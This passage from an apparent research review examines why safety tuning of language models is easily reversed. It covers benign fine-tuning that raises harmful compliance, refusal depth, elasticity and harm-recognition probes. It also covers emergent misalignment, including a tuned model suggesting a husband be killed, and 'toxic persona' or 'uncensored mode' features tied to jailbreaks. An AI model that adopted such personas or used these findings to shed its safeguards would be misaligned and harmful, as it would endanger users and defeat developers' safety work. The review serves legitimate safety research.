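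Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary contains a model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Feature Drift*, tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which *Feature Drift* also used, recovered 43%. Each found mostly the common features and missed the rare ones.

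The team then trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while forcing each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In one comparison, such a dictionary explained 79% of the variation, and a fully trained one explained 85%. Human-readable descriptions fitted the features of the constrained dictionaries almost as well as those of the fully trained ones. The constraint leaves room for learning, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained share fell to 58%, so dictionaries do learn something during ordinary training. But a nearly random dictionary might transfer from base to chat model about as well as a trained one. Until someone tests this, transfer shows little more than that a flexible set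 of directions can describe both models.

The objection does not show that new features exist. The bias also doesn't always favour reuse, since the artefacts that Minder and colleagues found made old features look new. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes reserving part of the dictionary for each model and part for what they share, so that the crosscoder is better at finding features exclusive to one model. However, the reserved parts may also fill with features that aren't exclusive.

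The best reply to the objection comes from experiments that don't depend on a dictionary. Lu and colleagues, for example, transferred the Assistant Axis from tuned models to base models. Later studies of harmful tuning likewise traced misaligned personas to features in the base model. But researchers chose each of these cases because they already suspected a connection. These results show that tuning reuses some important features, but not how much of the total change is reuse.

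A full inventory of a model's features would settle the question, but two of the teams that might have produced one now have other priorities. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding models' mechanisms, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that it has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

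In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the neurons of modern networks are mostly understandable as they are, and that researchers turned to learned dictionaries because they misread early evidence of tangled neurons. If the neurons of chat models are understandable in this way, researchers could compare the same neurons before and after tuning, as Yang and colleagues did for DPO, without a learned dictionary, which might favour either old features or new ones.

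## What further training brings back

Researchers can also test safety tuning without a learned dictionary, by training the tuned model a little more and checking how its behaviour changes. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that a small amount of further training can weaken a chat model's refusals, even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Safety tuning may therefore be shallow, though this result alone doesn't prove it.

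Current open models still have this weakness, but to very different degrees. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models by tuning them on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% before tuning, and its weakened versions complied with 34–84%. For the largest model, Qwen3 32B, the share rose from 2.1% to 13–22%. Nearly all the versions tuned on mathematics problems or medical questions kept refusing. Training runs that differed only in their random seed could end up 26 points apart.

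Developers can limit the loss by mixing safety examples into the new data, though some examples help far more than others. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) picked requests on which the model's own answer was furthest from a refusal. When these examples made up an extra 1% of the data, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 13.7% of test prompts, averaged over seven tasks, compared with 59.2% when the safety examples were chosen at random.

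All these models are open and fairly small. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in Llama and Qwen models but left open whether the largest commercial models share it.

### The first few tokens

One explanation is that safety tuning mostly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the token-by-token predictions of the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on the same harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

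A model can become much safer this way because the chance of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful answer, given that opening)

Suppose both factors are 0.9 in the base model, so the chance of a harmful answer is 0.81. If tuning lowers only the first factor, to 0.01, the chance falls to 0.009. If further training then raises the first factor back to 0.9, the chance returns to 0.81, because the second factor never changed.

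Ordinary tuning does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so training can rarely penalise what would follow.

Qi and colleagues also showed that base models could usually continue a refusal once given its opening words. Llama 2's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. This is good evidence for reweighting, because tuning only had to make such an opening likely. Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data can hardly explain the Llama 2 result, since that data ends before ChatGPT's release.

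Qi and colleagues tested whether the opening also explains the loss of safety by tuning chat models with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens. Ordinary tuning on a harmless summarising task raised Llama 2 chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate reached only 3.2%, and the model summarised almost as well. Protecting the opening therefore preserves most of the safe behaviour. The result is weaker evidence on whether safety tuning had changed anything later in the answer, because a model that opens with a refusal will nearly always finish it.

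The tuning method also affects how far into an answer the change reaches. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, its predictions differed from the base model's much further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100. The refusals of Qi and colleagues' model also held up better under fine-tuning on harmless data, but training on harmful answers could still undo them. The shallowness of the change therefore can't be the only reason that safety tuning is easy to reverse.

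### The pull of the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general cause, which they call elasticity. They argue that a model trained further tends to return to the distribution it learned from its largest dataset, and the pretraining dataset is far larger than the safety dataset.

They state this in terms of compression. A model that gives a token probability p can store it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Better prediction therefore means better compression. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ an even smaller set of new data. Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, adjusted so that the two are comparable. The theorem is

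dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives positive

where l = |D₃|/|D₂| is the relative amount of new data, k = |D₁|/|D₂| is the ratio of the two older datasets, and Θ means "of the same order as". As new data come in, the model gets worse on both older datasets, but about k times faster on the alignment data. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger, a disturbance that worsens γ₁ by 0.00001 worsens γ₂ by something like 0.1. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in series, of which the weaker one stretches further under the same force.

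The theorem assumes that one model learns all three datasets together, so the largest dominates the mixture. In practice, developers train on datasets in sequence, and later tuning includes no pretraining text that could move the model back toward its pretrained behavior. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues call its main theoretical limitation. It is best read as a model of why small datasets have less influence. The evidence for elasticity in real training comes from experiments.

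Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during supervised tuning and trained each checkpoint in a pair on the other's outputs. Moving a later checkpoint back towards an earlier one gave a lower training loss than moving the earlier one forward in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different training text, so the loss may have been lower partly because the earlier checkpoint's outputs were easier to predict.

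In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues tuned copies of a model on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then trained each copy on unsafe ones. The copies tuned on the most safe answers started out safest, but their safety fell fastest before levelling off, and they ended up less safe than the others. The researchers call the fast decline rebound and attribute it to the tuned model's distance from the pretrained one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a restoring force that grows as alignment takes the model further from its pretrained state.

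A simpler explanation could account for the speed of the decline. A model trained heavily on safe answers assigns unsafe text a very low probability, and training on low-probability text produces large weight updates. Safety could then decline quickly without any pull from pretraining, though this doesn't obviously explain why the copies that started out safest ended up least safe.

Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. That task doesn't involve safety or morality, so rebound may be a general property of recently learned tendencies.

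They report that rebound grew with the amount of pretraining and, in Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with model size. Cao and colleagues didn't find a similar trend among larger models. Of the three dense Qwen3 models they tested, the one with 32 billion parameters lost the least safety in the cases where refusal weakened. This suggests that larger models aren't always more fragile, but it doesn't refute elasticity, because Cao and colleagues tuned on harmless data.

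### Recognising harm without refusing

A third possibility is that further training leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but weakens its effect on the answer. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tested this with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They tuned the models on worked reasoning about mathematics, code and other problems, and trained two kinds of linear probe before and after. The harm-perception probe, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, stayed at about 0.98 accuracy in both models. The safety-decision probe, which predicts whether the model will refuse a harmful request, became much less accurate, and after the tuning it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

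That collapse is less dramatic than it sounds, because the decision probe had little accuracy to lose beyond what always guessing "refuse" would achieve. Before the training, the smaller model refused about 274 of the 300 test requests, so that guess would have been right 91% of the time. For the larger model the figure was 86%. The paper's introduction puts the tuned models' refusals at chance level, but this doesn't match its results. Harmful answers rose only from 10% to 20% in the smaller model and from 13% to 25% in the larger.

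The models may also have begun making the decision later, while they reason. Zhu and colleagues read the activations before the model began its answer, so their probe would miss a decision made during the reasoning. After the training, the smaller model wrote out a chain of reasoning first in 46% of its answers, and 41.7% of those answers were harmful, compared with 1.9% of the rest. Across the two models, two thirds of the harmful reasoning texts mentioned safety or ethics.

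Zhu and colleagues then repeated the training with a penalty on movement along a direction that separates refusal from compliance. Harmful answers fell back to 10% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger. In the smaller model, the share of reasoned answers that were harmful fell from 42% to 10%, which suggests that movement along this direction had contributed to the damage. The larger model improved mostly because it reasoned less often, and its reasoned answers were as harmful as before. The original problem didn't appear in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model or in small Gemma and Ministral models.

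Cao and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that recognition survives. They trained harmfulness probes on each original chat model, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. Unlike a newly trained probe, which could find the information in a new form, an unchanged probe works only if the old form is still there. They measured the gap between each probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread within each group, and compared it with the gap in the original model.

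| Where the frozen probe reads | Separation left where refusal weakened (median) | Separation left where refusal held (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token of the full prompt, just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

The probe worked about as well as before at the end of the request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained between the two at that position (a rank correlation of −0.87). Zhao and colleagues had separated harmfulness from refusal at these same two positions in chat models. The model also computes the first token of its answer at the second position, so the result fits the account based on the first few tokens.

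Tuning on answers is bound to change activations just before the answer, so Cao and colleagues also froze a control probe that detected whether a request was long. At that position, the control probe's separation fell to 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where refusal weakened. Some of the change is therefore general, but the loss of the harm signal follows the loss of refusal much more closely than the loss of the length signal does.

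Probes can't show causation, so Guo and colleagues tested it with activation patching. They copied the final layer's activation just before the answer from a safety-tuned model into its weakened version, which recovered 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing over complying. But the final layer's activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would reproduce the safety-tuned model's choice wherever the damage was. More usefully, they observed that the signal for refusal words still rose through the weakened model's later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and higher.

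They also found that starting the weakened models' answers with a refusal sharply reduced harmful answers, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one case, and inferred that safety representations had survived. But Qi and colleagues had shown that the same intervention worked on base models that had never had safety tuning. The intervention may therefore draw on what the model learned in pretraining, so its success doesn't show that anything from safety tuning is left.

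A model's recognition of harm even seems to grow as it writes a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the marker that opens the assistant's turn, inserting it partway through an answer, and probing the activations there. The later the marker came in the answer, the more clearly the probe detected harm.

Training on harmful data may do more damage to the model's recognition of harm. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), such training rotated directions related to harmfulness an average of 54 degrees away from those in the safety-tuned model. A defence that preserved most refusals reduced the rotation to 20 degrees. However, Cao and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' observation that harmful tuning left the harmfulness signal at the end of the request nearly unchanged.

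On balance, fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal mostly by weakening the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. This is reweighting, but by the later fine-tuning rather than the original safety tuning. The probing experiments all started from chat models, so a harm signal that survives could have come from either pretraining or the safety tuning.

### When pretraining never supplied the knowledge

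Further training brings back much less when pretraining left the material out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after removing documents on subjects related to biological threats. The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of this knowledge, and their general abilities were unaffected.

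The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. One such safeguard, which tunes a model to scramble its activations on the unwanted subject, quickly stopped working even when the model was further trained on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The same training gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

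Like the wrapper experiments on small models, this result suggests that quick recovery depends on knowledge that tuning left in place. Filtering isn't a complete defence, though, because the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

The comparison works less well for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist harmful further training better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. So although the filtering results are strong evidence that safety tuning leaves dangerous knowledge in place, they are weak evidence about where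 a model's willingness to share it comes from.

### Whether easy reversal means that tuning is shallow

A deep change can be easy to undo, so easy reversal doesn't show that safety tuning changed little. A car with a cut brake cable won't stop, however well the rest of the braking system works. Similarly, if a model's refusals depend on a link between recognizing a harmful request and responding to it, a small change to that link can disable them, however much or little safety tuning built on either side of it.

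Another problem with this argument is that it would also make the broad misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning count as shallow, since a little further training can often reverse it. And if whatever a model learned last is the easiest to overwrite, refusals may be fragile mainly because developers teach them near the end of training.

Guo and colleagues come closest to testing this. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on refusals, science questions or news, then trained every version further on the same harmless data. This weakened refusals far more than knowledge. The safety-tuned models had answered none of the harmful test requests before the further training, but gave harmful answers to roughly 60–86% of them afterwards. Accuracy on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen.

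The science knowledge wasn't new, which weakens this as evidence that safety is unusually fragile. Llama had scored 92.6% before the science tuning, which lowered its score slightly. The news results for Qwen are a better comparison, since tuning had raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the harmless training then lowered it only to 37.9. But that is one result on a different scale from refusals, and a small shift in probabilities can turn a refusal into compliance much more easily than it can erase a fact. The harmless training also did general damage to the original Llama chat model, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

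A cleaner experiment would start from one base model and teach it several new habits in the same stage, using equal amounts of data and training each habit to equal strength. One habit would be refusing harmful requests. Another would be a refusal with no moral basis, such as declining any question about bridges. A third would appear only late in an answer, such as closing with a proverb, and a fourth would be mildly harmful. The model would then be trained further on harmless data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that similarity between the new data and the safety data may also affect how much safety is lost, so the new data should be about equally similar to the examples used to teach each habit.

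| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Recent learning is easy to overwrite | All the habits fade at about the same rate |
| Safety tuning changes only the first few tokens | Both kinds of refusal fade quickly, while the closing proverb lasts longer |
| Models return to the pretraining distribution | Habits that are rare in pretraining text fade fastest, and the harmful habit lasts if such conduct is common there |
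| Tuning weakens the link from recognition to response | Refusals fade while a frozen probe still detects harmful requests or questions about bridges |

More than one of these explanations could be true, since further training might break a link by overwriting what the model learned recently. To separate the effect of recency from that of the amount of data, researchers could mix refusal examples throughout one model's pretraining and give another model the same examples at the end. The elasticity theorem depends only on the amount of data, so it predicts that both models' refusals will be equally fragile. If refusals learned at the end are much easier to undo, timing matters too.

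The experiment should also measure how quickly refusals come back. After a short run of harmless training, Guo and colleagues restored them completely with ten safety examples, but they didn't try the same ten examples on a model without earlier safety tuning. If such a model learned to refuse just as quickly, the fast recovery would reflect what the model learned in pretraining. If it learned much more slowly, some effect of the original safety tuning must have remained in the weights.

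## Tracing misaligned conduct to personas and pretraining text

Further training can also change a model's conduct far outside the subject of the new data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In an example from Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, a user says she has had enough of her husband and asks what to do, and the model suggests that having him killed "could be a fresh start". On a set of unrelated questions, the tuned model gave bad answers about 20% of the time and the original model 0%, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

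Coding examples teach a model nothing about marriage or murder, so the content of such answers must come from what it had already learned. The narrow tuning changes conduct in many areas at once, as if it had strengthened a character that the model could already play. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) predict that training on an answer will make the assistant more like the sort of person who would give it.

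A small calculation shows why narrow data could have a broad effect. Suppose a model treats the assistant as 99% likely to be a careful helper and 1% likely to be a saboteur. A careful helper leaves a security flaw in 2% of answers and a saboteur in 80%. After one flawed answer, the probability of a saboteur rises to 29%, and after two it is 94%. A saboteur would also give bad advice on unrelated topics, such as marriage, so training on flawed code could change those answers too. If the user had asked for insecure code, a careful helper would have written it as often as a saboteur, and the probabilities would not have changed. This matches a result Marks and colleagues describe, in which the same insecure code no longer made a model broadly misaligned when the prompts explicitly requested it.

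The simpler explanation, that tuning on bad data just wears away safety training, can't fully explain the misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. The comparison is imperfect because the version without safety training gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions even before that tuning, though only in a few narrow areas.

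### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

To look for a representation of the character in the network, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, because they thought the representations that matter for generalisation form in pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, ran 44 test questions through the model before and after, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

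They call the strongest of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. To interpret it, they searched an open collection of web text for the passages that activated it most, and found mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. Jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to adopt a persona also strongly activated it. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature's activity alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

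The feature became substantially more active with only 5% bad examples in the tuning data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic lines in fiction. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase them. Models tuned on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in the sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers, while models tuned on subtly wrong advice showed more activity in a feature for understatement. No tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern from any one feature, so tuning seems to strengthen a mixture of traits that varies with the data.

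Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it for inaccurate answers, it sometimes began to describe itself in its reasoning as a "bad boy" or as "AntiGPT". This is good evidence that the model already represented such a character. A reward is just a number and contains far less information than a set of written answers, so it could hardly specify a new character, though it could favour an existing one.

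Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples to restore the GPT-4o version that had learned from insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on 120 examples of good health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. By the end of the longer training runs, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Good advice in an unrelated area therefore seems to have restored the assistant's general character without fully undoing its habit of writing insecure code. Easy reversal is weak evidence that a change was shallow, as the experiments on further training showed, but the difference in how far these two behaviors recovered is more informative.

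The streetlight objection applies here too, because the dictionary was trained on pretraining data. Marks and colleagues raise the same objection about this whole line of evidence. It doesn't apply to the steering results, which show that a feature learned in pretraining is enough to produce the misaligned conduct. But those results don't rule out that tuning added something else.

### Persona vectors and shared directions

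Two other groups found similar directions without starting from a dictionary. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues identified directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, adding one of these directions causes the trait, and both prompts and training data can shift a model along it. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so whatever it activates must already be in the network. If training moves the model along the same direction, at least that part of the change reuses what was already there. The direction for evil also breaks down into smaller features, such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining passages about those subjects.

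In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from the difference in average activations between a misaligned model's bad answers and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to the aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them better behaved. Different sets of bad data had therefore pushed the models in a common direction.

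We would expect convergence if the direction already existed, but similar datasets might also lead a model to build similar new features. Researchers generated most of these datasets in similar ways, by prompting a language model for bad answers. The persona vectors are better evidence of reuse because prompts alone can activate them. The tests with OLMo 3 checkpoints are better evidence still, because directions for evil from early pretraining could steer the finished model.

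A later paper by Soligo and colleagues offers a reason why the effect is so broad. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that paper as finding that general misalignment is a more efficient and stable solution for a network than misalignment confined to one subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None of the schedules taught the model the advice equally well while leaving it clearly better behaved elsewhere. On the larger sets of test questions, the differences were no more than about five points out of 100.

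How often the character appears depends partly on the task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, paired each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) and tuned models on bad answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model tuned on harmful medical tutoring would also tutor badly in finance, but might still summarise a document fairly well. This is partly because an open question about money leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to summarise a passage about mathematics. But if tuning had simply swapped one character for another, the task in the training data shouldn't matter so much.

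Zhang and colleagues also tested whether misaligned models revert to the behavior of their base models. They scored base and misaligned models on the same questions, including 1,414 ordinary user questions, and found an average correlation of only about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variation. Even this may overstate the base models' influence, because some questions are more likely to draw harmful answers from any model. The result is evidence against the idea that training on bad data simply removes the assistant persona and exposes the base model. It is compatible with the persona account, in which tuning selects a particular character rather than the base model's average one.

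### Searching web text for the source

If these features come from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the kind of text they came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned one copy of each of four open chat models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another copy on good advice about the same subject. Comparing the two copies cancels changes that come from the subject alone. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and a language model judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

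The copies tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for the copies tuned on good advice. For each model, the researchers listed the 200 features that bad advice had strengthened most and the 200 it had weakened most. Most of these features had no obvious connection to morality and concerned things like conversation structure. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers picked 25 to 39 promising features per model based on their descriptions, then steered the model with each one.

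| Model | Misaligned answers after tuning on bad advice | Misaligned answers when steering the original model with its strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |

The feature behind the 62% activates on attempts to talk a chatbot into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, much like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Turning up the first feature made Gemma 3 describe itself as a harmful assistant and generate cruel plans. Only about a fifth of the chosen features produced misalignment, and its form varied. One in Gemma 2 led to declarations of world domination and another to rigid rules about how men and women should behave.

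Steering can disturb a network in many ways, so Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model from the same lists. In the three smaller models, the random features' best misalignment rates averaged 0.06–0.20%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen features, so a feature's meaning matters. But how much tuning had strengthened a feature did not predict how well it could steer the model.

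The researchers could also reverse the misalignment. Turning down one feature in Gemma 2 cut the misalignment rate to around 1%, and in Llama after medical tuning, turning up a feature for the assistant's role cut it from 23% to 1.7%. But the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it when turned down, so a feature that can make a model behave badly isn't necessarily the one through which tuning caused the behavior. Similarly, the toxic neurons in GPT-2 could produce toxic text but accounted for only part of what DPO changed.

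The steering results also don't establish where these features came from. Vetter and colleagues correctly conclude that the features existed before the harmful tuning, but they started from finished chat models. Safety tuning often includes examples of jailbreaks, so a feature for "uncensored" chatbots could have formed at that stage. Showing that the features came from pretraining requires evidence from the pretraining text itself.

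The researchers took one million web documents from the open pretraining data for OLMo 3, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had caused misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports by vigilantes who presented harm as self-defence. Features for sarcasm were active on blogs and opinion pieces that covered many subjects but shared a mocking tone. So the features don't always correspond to text that is harmful in itself, and a filter for harmful subjects would miss much of what activates them.

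This corpus was a stand-in, because the developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data. Much of that data probably also comes from web crawls, so it is likely to contain similar documents. A more basic problem is that a document can activate a feature without having helped to form it. A model that learned about manipulation from novels would presumably recognise it in a forum post too. To find out which documents formed a feature, researchers would have to add or remove them and pretrain the model again.

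### Why villainous text did not make a villain

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on the documents they had found, which takes less compute than new pretraining. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 high-scoring documents and had a language model write a user prompt to fit each one. In one version, the answer was the original human text with web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration. The table gives the results for the two Gemma models, each fine-tuned on text derived from its own feature.

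| Answers in the training data | Learning rate | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned / incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned / incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.00001 | 0.4% / 46% | 2.5% / 20% |
| Human-written | 0.0001 | 2.3% / 73% | 4.6% / 32% |
| Synthetic | 0.00001 | 2.1% / 5% | 2.1% / 5% |
| Synthetic | 0.0001 | 6.3% / 16% | 10.4% / 10% |

The human-written text did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, while the synthetic pairs did. Pairs made from one Gemma model's documents also produced it in the other model, at rates of up to 10.8%. The subject matter contributed too, since synthetic pairs based on villainous documents gave a rate of 10.4% in Gemma 3 at the higher learning rate, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents.

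This complicates the view that a model learns its villains from such documents, since training on more of them might then be expected to make it behave more like a villain. But a document about a villain teaches a model to write about villains, and a chatbot's conduct changes when it speaks as one in response to a user's request for help. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful tuning ties a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic answers do this efficiently because they already have the form of an assistant's reply. On this account, the tuning is still a reweighting, because it changes when the model adopts a character it had already learned.

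The contrast is not clear-cut, because training on human text made the models incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. At the higher learning rate, only 27% of Gemma 2's answers were coherent after training on human text. About 8.6% of those were misaligned, compared with 7.5% of the coherent answers after synthetic training. For Gemma 3, the figures were 6.7% after human text and 11.5% after synthetic training. At the lower learning rate, neither the human text nor the synthetic pairs produced much misalignment. The experiment shows that the human documents don't produce a coherent, misaligned assistant, but it is weaker evidence that they don't push a model towards misalignment at all. However, random human documents had much the same effect as villainous ones, so some of the bad answers may simply result from damage to the model.

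Other work on human-written data gives conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and did find broad misalignment, which suggests that the question-and-answer format matters more than whether a machine wrote the text. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. The persona account doesn't explain this well, because a helpful chemistry answer is hardly evidence of a villainous character. A general weakening of the model's safety training seems more likely.

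Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of good and bad human answers and also saw misaligned responses, but these came with incoherence. Among models that were still coherent, misalignment stayed below 1% for every dataset. The researchers think the misaligned responses are probably a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment. A better test would fine-tune some models on harmful advice that people wrote in reply to real questions and others on a machine's paraphrase of the same advice, then compare models that were equally coherent afterwards.

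### Changing what a model reads about AI

Following up on the document search requires an experiment that changes the pretraining text while holding the tuning fixed. Tice and colleagues did this for one kind of text, writing about AI systems. Besides the model already described, which had extra documents about well-behaved AI, they pretrained three others: one on ordinary web text, one on the same text with most of the discussion of AI removed, and one with a similar number of extra documents about badly behaved AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens.

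Each test question put the model in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. Some questions came from articles and blog posts, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and the team wrote no matching documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
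|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the more convincing test, because the extra documents nearly gave away the answers to the other questions. Only the good examples clearly carried over to new situations, so the evidence that stories of dangerous AI make a model worse comes mainly from removing them. But the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, so the filtered model also differed from the ordinary one in other ways.

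All four models then went through the same supervised tuning and DPO. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This is strong evidence that a difference in pretraining can survive identical tuning. The difference may have survived partly because the tuning did little to counteract it. The safety data concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by AI systems.

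After tuning, the model pretrained on extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to target. If so, pretraining gave the model a clearer concept of misbehaviour, and tuning used that concept to steer the model away from it. That would be a good example of reweighting, but nobody has looked inside these models to check.

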